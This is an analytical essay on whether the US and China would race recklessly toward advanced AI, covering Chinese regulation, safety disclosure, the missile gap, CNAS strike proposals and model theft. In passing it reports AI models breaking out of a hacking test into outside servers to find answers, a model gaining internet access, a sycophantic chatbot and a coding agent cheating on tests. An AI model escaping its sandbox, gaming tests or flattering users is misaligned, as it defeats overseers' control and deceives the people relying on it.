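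All these calculations take the danger of racing as given. If wishful advisers convinced the trailing side in that example that the risk was 1 per cent instead of 15, for the same gain in speed, its threshold for pausing after the leader had paused would rise from 3.6 to about 67.

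## How China's government weighs speed against control

China's leaders want AI to make the economy grow, but they also want the Communist Party to keep control of whatever Chinese companies build, and these aims often conflict. Formal models don't capture this conflict because they give each government a single, fixed view of how bad a catastrophe would be. Some sceptics of the race think the desire for control would restrain China even if it were far behind. Their opponents think Beijing wants human-level AI as much as Washington does but talks about it less.

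### The case that Beijing is not racing

The Chinese Communist Party has been willing to damage China's technology industry to keep control of it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how, from 2020 to 2022, regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and nearly destroyed a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. The argument is that if the party will not tolerate a company that grows too powerful, it has even less reason to build a machine that could disobey it.

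In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that China is not racing to AGI. They report that most of the party's influential advisers see today's models as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They doubt that the top leaders want AGI, since the leaders had not made it a national target by 2025. They also saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view, American companies are mostly racing each other and use the threat of a Chinese AGI to fend off regulation.

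Officials have pushed hardest for ordinary industries to use AI. The government's AI Plus plan promotes it in manufacturing, scientific research, education and health care. In August 2025 the cabinet set a target of more than 90 per cent take-up of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030. Local governments compete to show enthusiasm. For example, the government of Liaoning, a province of old heavy industry, wants an AI sector worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, according to Singer and Sheehan.

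Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds the same priorities among companies. Chinese developers compete to get more out of each chip, to spread their free models worldwide, and to put AI into cars, phones and robots. Alibaba, for example, stores its models' numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory the models need. Brookings attributes these priorities partly to government policy and partly to necessity, because Chinese companies cannot buy enough advanced chips to compete on scale. Some of the apparent difference in ambition may therefore be a response to American export controls.

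### The case that it is

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) take the opposite view in *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They say AGI is a goal of DeepSeek, other Chinese companies and the national government.

Their main evidence is a state-backed programme in Wuhan. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" there with Huawei and a local development zone. Researchers led by Peking University arrived the next year to build a "social simulator", a model of a city's people and services that officials could use to predict the effects of their decisions. China's main science funding body included such work in its January 2025 guide to AGI research. The researchers hope AI that learns from real factories and streets will become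 more general than a chatbot trained on text.

The Wuhan programme weakens the argument from control. Its designers want to build the party's values into the AI from the start and then use the AI to supervise society. A government that prizes control may therefore want a very capable system if it trusts its engineers to make the system obey, though it could lose control if it is overconfident.

The programme is better evidence of ambition than of racing. In September 2024 the Wuhan AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Running nonstop, it would take about 14 months to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max, and about 40 years for Grok 4. All of Wuhan expected to have 75 times that capacity in 2025, but spread across many centres and users. The Wuhan researchers also hope to succeed with methods that need less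 data, so they may not need as much computation as Grok 4 did.

### Claim and reply

In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Believer cites a spring 2023 meeting where the Politburo, a council of the Communist Party's senior leaders, stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The Skeptic answers that the term can also mean AI that handles many different tasks, and that the party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained it in roughly that way a couple of months later. The industry ministry then included "AGI" in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The ministry asked for data centres with 1,024 advanced chips, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

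This reply also applies to some of the CSET evidence. Hannas and colleagues translate similar phrases in Wuhan's documents as AGI, but a local official may have meant only a general-purpose system that many factories could share.

The Believer then points out that in January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years. The Skeptic replies that this is $28 billion a year, and that cautious state bankers will divide it among chips, robots, new materials and much else. Stargate, an American data-centre project, aimed to spend $100 billion a year on computing power alone.

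The Believer dismisses calming statements from Chinese leaders as diplomacy. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that China would not join in "unrestrained international competition", he might only have wanted to avoid alarming Washington. The Skeptic points to how the government treated Baidu, a large search company. Baidu had a first version of its chatbot ready in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, but regulators made the company wait months for a licence to release it to the general public. This is the Skeptic's best point, because the government held back a leading Chinese company when China knew it was behind.

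ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic has the better argument about government policy, but adds that company founders, officials and investors in China want different things. Among the founders, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI", and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, calls AGI his company's ultimate goal. Wu argues that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry in history. He can have this commercial motive without expecting AGI to give China a decisive strategic advantage.

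The evidence that companies are serious has grown since then. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 that showed Liang's devotion to AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence.

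The government's position has changed less. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Thompson that China's leaders care more about AI than about any other technology, but mainly because it can help many industries. He said they do not treat each new result as a sign that AGI is near. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), an article in the party's theory journal *Qiushi* by the head of a state research institute, calls the development of AI a strategic question for China. That strong language is also compatible with a long industrial contest that has no end point.

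### Warnings for readers at home

Several official Chinese documents address the danger of losing control of AI. The 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. A safety framework from a national standards committee lists as risks AI that copies itself without permission and AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Beijing released an updated risk framework in September 2026, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

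Party publications have become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a hacking test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently in search of the answers. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, compared the models to an exam candidate who leaves the room to search the teacher's desk. Zhong wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and urged governments to keep AI under human control. In mid-November *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication, though others may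 read it as the journal's own view rather than new policy.

The party prints these warnings in Chinese in journals that its own officials read, which is good but not conclusive evidence that they are sincere and not just diplomacy. The November article came out days before President Xi Jinping met President Trump. Zhong also uses the OpenAI escape to accuse the United States of paying too little attention to safety, so the warning is useful as propaganda. And Zhong says that refusing to develop AI is never the answer to the risk.

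Other official writers play down the danger. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in another party journal, Yang (2026) insists that AI is a tool of production, not a new kind of mind. But in January 2026 People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), which features Zeng Yi, a researcher who thinks safety should come first. China Daily printed excerpts in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026). Zeng works at the Institute of Automation, which is also leading the AGI programme in Wuhan.

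The wording can also mislead foreign readers, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. China Media Project (2025) argues that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. For years, when Chinese officials spoke of AI safety, they mostly meant keeping forbidden political content out of a system's answers.

The sceptics also claim both that China's leaders do not believe in AGI and that they fear it will escape control, but leaders who do not believe in AGI have little reason to fear this. If they do fear it, they must think AGI possible, and may also think that a rival could build it first. Every sincere warning in *Qiushi* therefore makes it more likely both that Beijing will be careful and that it will come to see the stakes as Washington's hawks do.

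So far Beijing has not accepted any proposal to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to pace their work, and for tighter controls on chip exports to make this feasible for the United States. China's foreign ministry called his essay "fearmongering". In the state newspaper Global Times, Qi's report *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) presented the plan as another way to contain China. Two days earlier, Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), in the same newspaper, had argued that no winner could escape the risks of AI.

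Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find that most of the official anger was about how Amodei wrote about China, and that Chinese experts were more often sceptical than hostile. Some influential advisers privately expressed interest in pacing to them. As the trailing side, China had a sound reason to object to Amodei's plan, whatever its view of the danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the trailing side is likely to lose if a pause preserves the gap, and Amodei's plan would have widened the gap first.

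### Control and growth by turns

Singer and Sheehan offer the best evidence on how China behaves when it thinks it is behind, because they compare the same government at different times. They find that Chinese leaders loosen control over AI companies when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. A weak economy also pushes them to loosen control, since strict rules then do more economic harm.

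| Period | China's position, as its leaders saw it | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, hardly any rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level, or ahead in some fields | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Fines, and rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules on chatbots, a delayed AI law |
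| From early 2025 | Close to the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Some new controls, with a push for wide adoption |

The first period began with a national plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's investment in AI companies in 2017, up from 11 per cent the year before. The science ministry was in charge, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had a marginal role.

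By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed that China had caught up. The internet regulator took the lead in making rules, requiring companies to register their recommendation algorithms and requiring labels on synthetic images and video. Some of its demands, such as a duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

This confidence ended when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a month after the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and everything their systems produced was true and accurate, which is impossible. After scholars published objections and companies lobbied, the final version in July dropped or softened many of the demands. The economic planning ministry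 signed it second, after the regulator, which reflected the ministry's growing influence. The government also put off a general law on AI. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese legal scholar, expressed the prevailing view in an analysis titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the leaders' confidence in China's technology, although the economy remained weak. Provincial officials reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of the company's employees handed in their passports. The regulator required labels on AI-generated content. Singer and Sheehan, writing that July, did not know whether the government would put control or growth first, because technological confidence and the economy had always moved together before.

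Their own figures suggest an earlier exception. From 2017 to 2020, the economy grew steadily, leaders thought China was behind in AI, and policy was loose. In 2025, growth was weak, leaders felt confident, and policy became somewhat stricter. Both times, the leaders' view of the technological gap predicted policy better than the economy did. The evidence is thin, since regulators had barely begun to think about AI in 2017 and the figures cover only four periods in one country.

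### Whether a wider gap would loosen safety rules

If the pattern holds, China's government would respond to a widening gap by approving new systems more easily, postponing legislation and giving economic planners more say. The rules it relaxed in 2023 were mainly about political content and the accuracy of chatbots. Dropping the requirement that developers guarantee every answer is true does not make them more likely to lose control of their systems, so such a response would not mean that China cared less about that risk.

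Attention to catastrophic risk grew in China while the country thought it was behind. Senior academics with government connections began warning about loss of human control. China sent representatives to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and in July 2024 the party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. But months later there was still no clear sign of a government body to do this. Official talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024 had also stalled, partly because China sent mostly diplomats and few technical experts.

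The record therefore supports a narrower prediction, that falling further behind would probably delay the binding rules against loss of control that China still needs. It has had few such rules to relax. The rules of July 2023 do not apply to a system that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese model could therefore break out of a laboratory test, as OpenAI's models did, before it needed a licence.

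China's government has regulated AI more strictly when it believed the country was level with the United States, and more loosely when it believed the country had fallen behind. This pattern also fits poorly with formal models in which a close race is the most dangerous kind. Widening the American lead, for example through tighter export controls, could therefore weaken Chinese regulation while slowing Chinese developers.

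The events of 2026 fit the pattern but do not confirm it. In June Yang was still lamenting China's dependence on foreign chips and its awkward position of always "chasing". The most explicit warnings came after Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. But OpenAI disclosed its models' escape that same month, which could have alarmed Chinese officials whether or not they thought China was catching up.

Fear of unrest gives the party another reason for control, however far China trails. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, reports that concern about unemployment caused by AI has risen sharply over two years, and that the party now also worries about public anxiety itself. Singer, in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, thinks China may be the first country to face these problems on a national scale. These concerns might lead the government to slow the spread of AI through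 offices and factories, but they would give it less reason to slow a laboratory building a more powerful model in private.

### What developers publish about safety

Chinese companies publish very little about the safety of their models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. For 813 models, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind.

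The largest American developers usually publish a long report on dangerous abilities and safety tests, often called a system card, with each major model. They sometimes disclose embarrassing failures too, and Zhong could write about the escape at OpenAI only because the company had admitted it. American practice is clearly more open, but how much more is uncertain because SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases. Its list of 857 models must include many minor ones, which an American company might also release without a report.

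Companies may also test their systems without publishing the results. Chinese developers register their public chatbots with the internet regulator, whose staff check how the chatbots answer politically sensitive questions. The developers may therefore be more answerable to officials than to the public. Around the time of R1's release, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments that closely resembled those foreign developers had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Outsiders cannot check whether companies keep these commitments if the companies do not publish their test results.

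The lack of tests before launch matters more in China because many of its leading models are free to download. Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that such models show the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a user or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once the weights are public. If a test reveals a danger a month after release, the company can no longer keep the model from anyone.

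Chinese companies may publish little because nobody makes them, so these figures do not show that they cut corners because they are behind. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, gave Thompson another explanation. He said Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who let others pay for discovery, and they expect to use American work on alignment and security too. This would make them less reckless than they look if the Americans published their safety methods and the methods worked on Chinese models. But it would be dangerous if the Americans kept their best methods secret, because Chinese laboratories would then have capable models without the methods needed to make them safe.

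A yearly count would be more informative than the total. If the share of models with published tests fell after ChatGPT appeared and rose after DeepSeek's success, the companies would be following the same pattern as the government. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks it is becoming harder for the Chinese industry to treat safety as a side issue.

### Restraint or incapacity

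China has too few advanced chips to race the way the United States does, so it may be calm only because it lacks the means. If so, Beijing would start to race as soon as it could.

Two facts count against the idea that China's government is racing recklessly. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that their owners spread them among small data centres and left many underused. A government in a hurry could have concentrated them. And when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip makers, according to Brookings. Chinese companies could have used those chips at once.

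China's restraint could have at least three reasons. Its officials may fear losing control, they may not expect superintelligence soon, or they may expect a long contest and not want to depend on American supplies. Any of these could lead them to scatter their chips and protect their manufacturers, so those choices don't show which reason is right. The reasons would lead to different behaviour once conditions change.

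| What happens | If leaders fear losing control | If they lack chips | If they doubt superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips become plentiful | The largest training runs still wait for safety tests | Developers scale up at once | Most chips go to factories and services |
| A leading model fails a test for loss of control | Regulators delay it, at a cost to the company | The company releases it anyway | Nobody may have run the test |
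| AI begins to speed up AI research | The government sets limits on self-improvement | The government pools chips for a national project | Leaders change their minds, in either direction |

The evidence to the end of 2025 fits a mixture of too few chips and doubt about superintelligence. Fear has become a more plausible explanation since the summer of 2026, but the evidence for it is articles and frameworks for which the party has given up little. Doubt is the least reassuring explanation in the long run because a single dramatic result could remove it. China's earlier conduct would then be a poor guide to what its leaders would do. They might also respond to being in second place with a fear of falling behind, which openDemocracy traces to the Century of Humiliation, the period from the 1840s when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China.

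Zhipu's plan for a model that trains itself could be the first real test of whether China's regulators will give up speed for safety. They would be doing so if they made the company prove that it could stop the process, and accepted months of delay while American developers went ahead. The licence rules for public chatbots don't give them the power to demand that proof, so they would have to act before Zhipu had anything to sell.

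## How the United States acts when it fears falling behind

The United States has never clearly trailed China in AI, so nobody has seen how it would act if it did. The best evidence comes from times when Americans feared they were losing a race. One of those scares, over missiles, had mostly faded by the mid-1960s.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A month later a panel of advisers, the Gaither committee, secretly warned President Dwight Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Journalists and Democratic senators accused Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind.

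Eisenhower doubted that the United States trailed the Soviet Union in missiles. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, but he couldn't cite the photographs in public without revealing the flights. He sped up several missile programmes but rejected the Gaither committee's most expensive proposal, a national system of fallout shelters. John F. Kennedy then campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Weeks after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that it did not exist. In September 1961 analysts with new satellite photographs cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, though the Soviet Union had only four.

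The build-up continued anyway. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara admitted that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

The airborne alert is a better example of recklessness than building too many missiles, which is wasteful but not necessarily reckless. To protect its bombers from a surprise attack, the US Air Force kept some of them in flight with hydrogen bombs on board. In January 1961 one of these aircraft broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Fear of Soviet missiles helps to explain why the flights began, but not why they continued until 1968, years after the government knew that it was ahead.

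The United States wrongly believed it was behind, so it built more weapons and accepted a risk of accidents. Its build-up also put pressure on the Soviet Union, which really was behind. In 1962 Khrushchev risked nuclear war by secretly sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba. He did this partly to offset the American lead, although historians disagree about how much that mattered to him compared with protecting Cuba from invasion.

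### What changed after DeepSeek

The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. That order had required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke it, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But Trump had promised to revoke the order during his campaign, so R1 gave him a justification for a decision he had already made.

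Much of what followed also had earlier roots.

| Policy | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal safety rules | Developers had to report some safety tests | Trump revoked the order, and his 2025 AI Action Plan called for fewer rules |
| Chip exports | Broad controls on China from October 2022 | Washington loosened several controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 |
| Military AI | The Pentagon's budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 | A January 2026 strategy called for faster adoption |
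| Official language | Keep China from reaching AGI first | Achieve "global dominance" in AI |

The export controls are the hardest part of this record to explain as fear of falling behind, because President Biden's officials imposed them while the United States was ahead. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy discussions shifted in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China. A commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in 2021 for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. After the release of ChatGPT, several of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

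Trump then loosened the controls while China was catching up. Transformer attributes the change to a different idea of winning. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Officials who measure the race by market share can worry about losing it and still want to sell chips to China.

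Official language moved in two directions. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, complained that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 treated China mainly as an economic challenge, and that the 2026 defence strategy held out hope of "a decent peace". Yet on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy based on the view that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. This comes close to an official defence of cutting corners. However, the strategy concerns the armed forces' use of AI, not the training of a superintelligence, and Hegseth adopted it when American models were ahead.

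American alarm grew again in 2026. In May, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* warned that China was quickly eroding the American lead, and suggested that it was also stirring up opposition to data centres in the United States. Yet the United States still had far greater resources. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a congressional committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, so the American companies would each spend on average about nine times as much a year, although their figure may include spending on things other than AI. Chan said that if the contest came down to computing power and AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

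Kimi K3 increased the alarm in July but did not settle American policy. In early September, a collection of expert views from CNAS (2026) still treated it as an open question whether to restrict China's access to the best chips and how to regulate Chinese open models. By then the two governments were setting up a channel for AI talks, as their leaders had agreed in May.

On this record, the change of president in January 2025 explains American policy better than the size of China's lag does. The Biden administration, which believed the United States was ahead, restricted chip exports and asked for safety reports. The Trump administration reversed much of both while the country was still ahead. China's government, by contrast, tended to loosen its rules when it felt behind.

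### Who gains from the alarm

During the missile gap, the Air Force and its suppliers stood to gain from the belief that the country was behind. AI companies have a similar interest today. Transformer, drawing on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces their use of competition with China as an argument to 2017. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

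Companies have also used this argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website that warned voters the bill would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill that September, four months before R1 appeared. In its later proposals for the federal AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for looser copyright rules on training data and for more data centres.

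The companies disagree about what beating China requires. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls because it fears China could build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, a speech about the race may be better evidence of what the speaker wants than of what the government would do if it were losing.

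The companies may still be right about China, and some may sincerely believe what they say. Transformer is not neutral either. Its article discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research institutes that shaped Biden's export controls.

Even when American talk of a race is only a lobbying tactic, it may weaken the people in Beijing who are most likely to favour restraint. The AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. It came out during a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

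The argument that regulation would help China has not always stopped regulation at home. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, eight months after R1's release, when that argument should have been most persuasive. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### What competition does to developers

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that competition among American companies already leads them to cut corners, even without a Chinese rival ahead of them.

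His first piece of evidence is that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if other developers did so. His second is that companies were giving outside testers less time. In 2023, companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks.

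Brundage accepts that better testing methods could explain some of this acceleration. But he reasons that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known or easily found problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes cheated on programming problems. This is suggestive but not proof, because newer models do more things for more people and so could show more faults after release even if testing were as thorough as before. A stronger test would compare how many hours each company spent testing its models in months when a rival was close behind and in months when it was not.

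Brundage also expects the consequences to grow as governments adopt AI for national security, because the haste that produces a flattering chatbot could then cause a serious security failure.

The events of 2026 gave mixed evidence. In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), critics cited that decision in November when they called the company unsafe. The decision removed one of the few public constraints on what the company might do under pressure, though dropping a promise to pause is not the same as skipping a safety test. It fits the formal models, in which a developer that pauses alone loses ground and makes the world only slightly safer.

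OpenAI, by contrast, reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also announced a two-week pause of some training in August. OpenAI now does its most advanced training without a live internet connection and requires a written safety argument before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

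The September pause lasted 11 days, or 5 to 9 per cent of an American lead over China of four to eight months. So OpenAI could stop without much risk of losing first place to a Chinese company, although its American competitors were much closer. The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down after a frightening incident. It is weaker evidence of what the same company would do if it were six months behind, or if the danger were only a forecast.

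The federal government has introduced voluntary reviews of new models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to give a government institute early access to their models. The reviews are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which fear of China ends all oversight. But because companies can decline them, the reviews constrain a company less when it is more tempted to hurry. Washington does not license models, so it cannot hold one back by refusing a licence, as Beijing did with Baidu's chatbot.

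### The proposal to strike data centres

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on 27 August, is the most direct American discussion of what the United States should do if it falls behind. Written by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, it considers how the United States and China might behave as AGI approached. Newspapers soon reduced it to the one idea in The Star's typical headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

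Stokes does not predict that AGI will arrive. He assumes, for the sake of the analysis, that it is imminent or already exists, and then divides the contest into four phases:

- Both states are pursuing AGI.
- One of them is on the verge of building it.
- One has it and the other does not.
- Both have it.

The strikes belong to the second and third phases, if China is ahead. Stokes thinks China might take the lead through a surprise breakthrough, possibly in robotics. Washington would then have diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. Some of these could be preventive attacks, launched before China had AGI. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) reports Stokes as saying that conventional weapons could destroy a data centre, and that sabotage by cyberattack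 might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

CNAS's formal recommendation, more modest than the headlines, is that the government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Officials would have to work out which buildings to hit and with which weapons, what intelligence would justify an attack, and how likely it was to start a general war. RAND already runs similar exercises for AI crises more broadly, with participants playing the president's senior security advisers. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China that include AGI on the agenda. He warns that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

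The report's own analysis gives several reasons to doubt that a strike would be worthwhile. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley. He also concedes that the four phases might blur together if AGI arrived gradually or in a way that was hard to observe. Washington then could not be sure when China had reached the point meant to justify a strike.

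The missile gap shows how badly a country can misjudge a rival's progress. American analysts had spy planes and were counting large objects, yet they overestimated the Soviet missile force for years. If Washington had attacked because of a bad estimate in 1959, it would have been attacking a missile force that barely existed. A Chinese laboratory's progress towards AGI would be much harder to photograph than missiles were.

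William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, said that bombing data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". By the definition used here, he is right if the United States would accept the risk of nuclear war only because it was behind. But Stokes is a think-tank analyst, and a request to study an option is not a decision to use it. Armed forces plan for many wars that their governments never intend to fight.

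Planning a strike also carries a danger. Dong Sun Lee's study of declining powers suggests that they are most likely to go to war when they have a plan they expect to bring a quick victory. A list of a few dozen data centres would look like such a plan, especially to a president who had just learned of a Chinese breakthrough and had only weeks to respond. A planning exercise might make a strike less likely if it showed how quickly the fighting could spread, but it could make one more likely if it ended with the destruction of the data centres.

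### If the United States did fall behind

The missile gap suggests that the United States would first respond to falling behind by building more. Congress would probably fund more data centres and power plants, and officials would waive rules that slowed their construction. In the 1950s, building extra missiles was expensive and wasteful, but the missiles could not act against their owners. A hurried effort to build superintelligence could produce a system that can, so the same response could be catastrophic.

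The government would have few federal safety rules to relax. Unless Washington took control of the work, the companies would still make most of the decisions about how long to test a model or whether to stop training it. Their written policies in 2025 already allowed them to weaken their safeguards if competitors did, and the companies could easily count a Chinese laboratory as a competitor.

The United States' advantage in computing power makes a desperate gamble less likely. If China took the lead with a better method, the United States would still have far more computing power and could use it to catch up once its researchers understood that method. Unlike Japan in 1941, it would not face steadily worsening chances, so it would have less reason to attack before it was too late. It would have a strong reason to find out what China had discovered, and CNAS recommends that Washington prepare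 to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stokes thinks China's own alleged thefts justify this, though he says that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technological secrets.

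## Stealing or copying the leader's models

A trailing power that can copy what the leader has built does not have to race recklessly to avoid defeat. Either the United States or China might try this. Americans usually suspect China of copying, but CNAS has advised Washington to prepare to steal Chinese AGI. A state could steal the leader's model weights or research methods, distil the leader's models, or build on models that anyone may download.

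### What each kind of copying yields

Stealing the weights gives the thief the most at once, because they are a complete model, possibly one the leader has not released. The thief doesn't have to train the model but still has to run it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per learned number for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, while generating a token takes about two per learned number. If the leader trained on 30 trillion tokens, the thief saves enough computation to generate about 90 trillion. But 100,000 copies working as automated researchers, each producing 100 tokens a second, would use that much in 15 weeks. A thief with few chips could therefore have the leader's best model and still do far less research with it than the leader.

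Stolen research methods take longer to use, since the thief needs enough chips for a full training run, but they can also improve every later model. Some research is valuable even without a model. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened current encryption (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their cryptographic research (Ma, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026). The two companies also warned that American labs are "not the only research labs", so a rival might make the same discoveries without stealing them.

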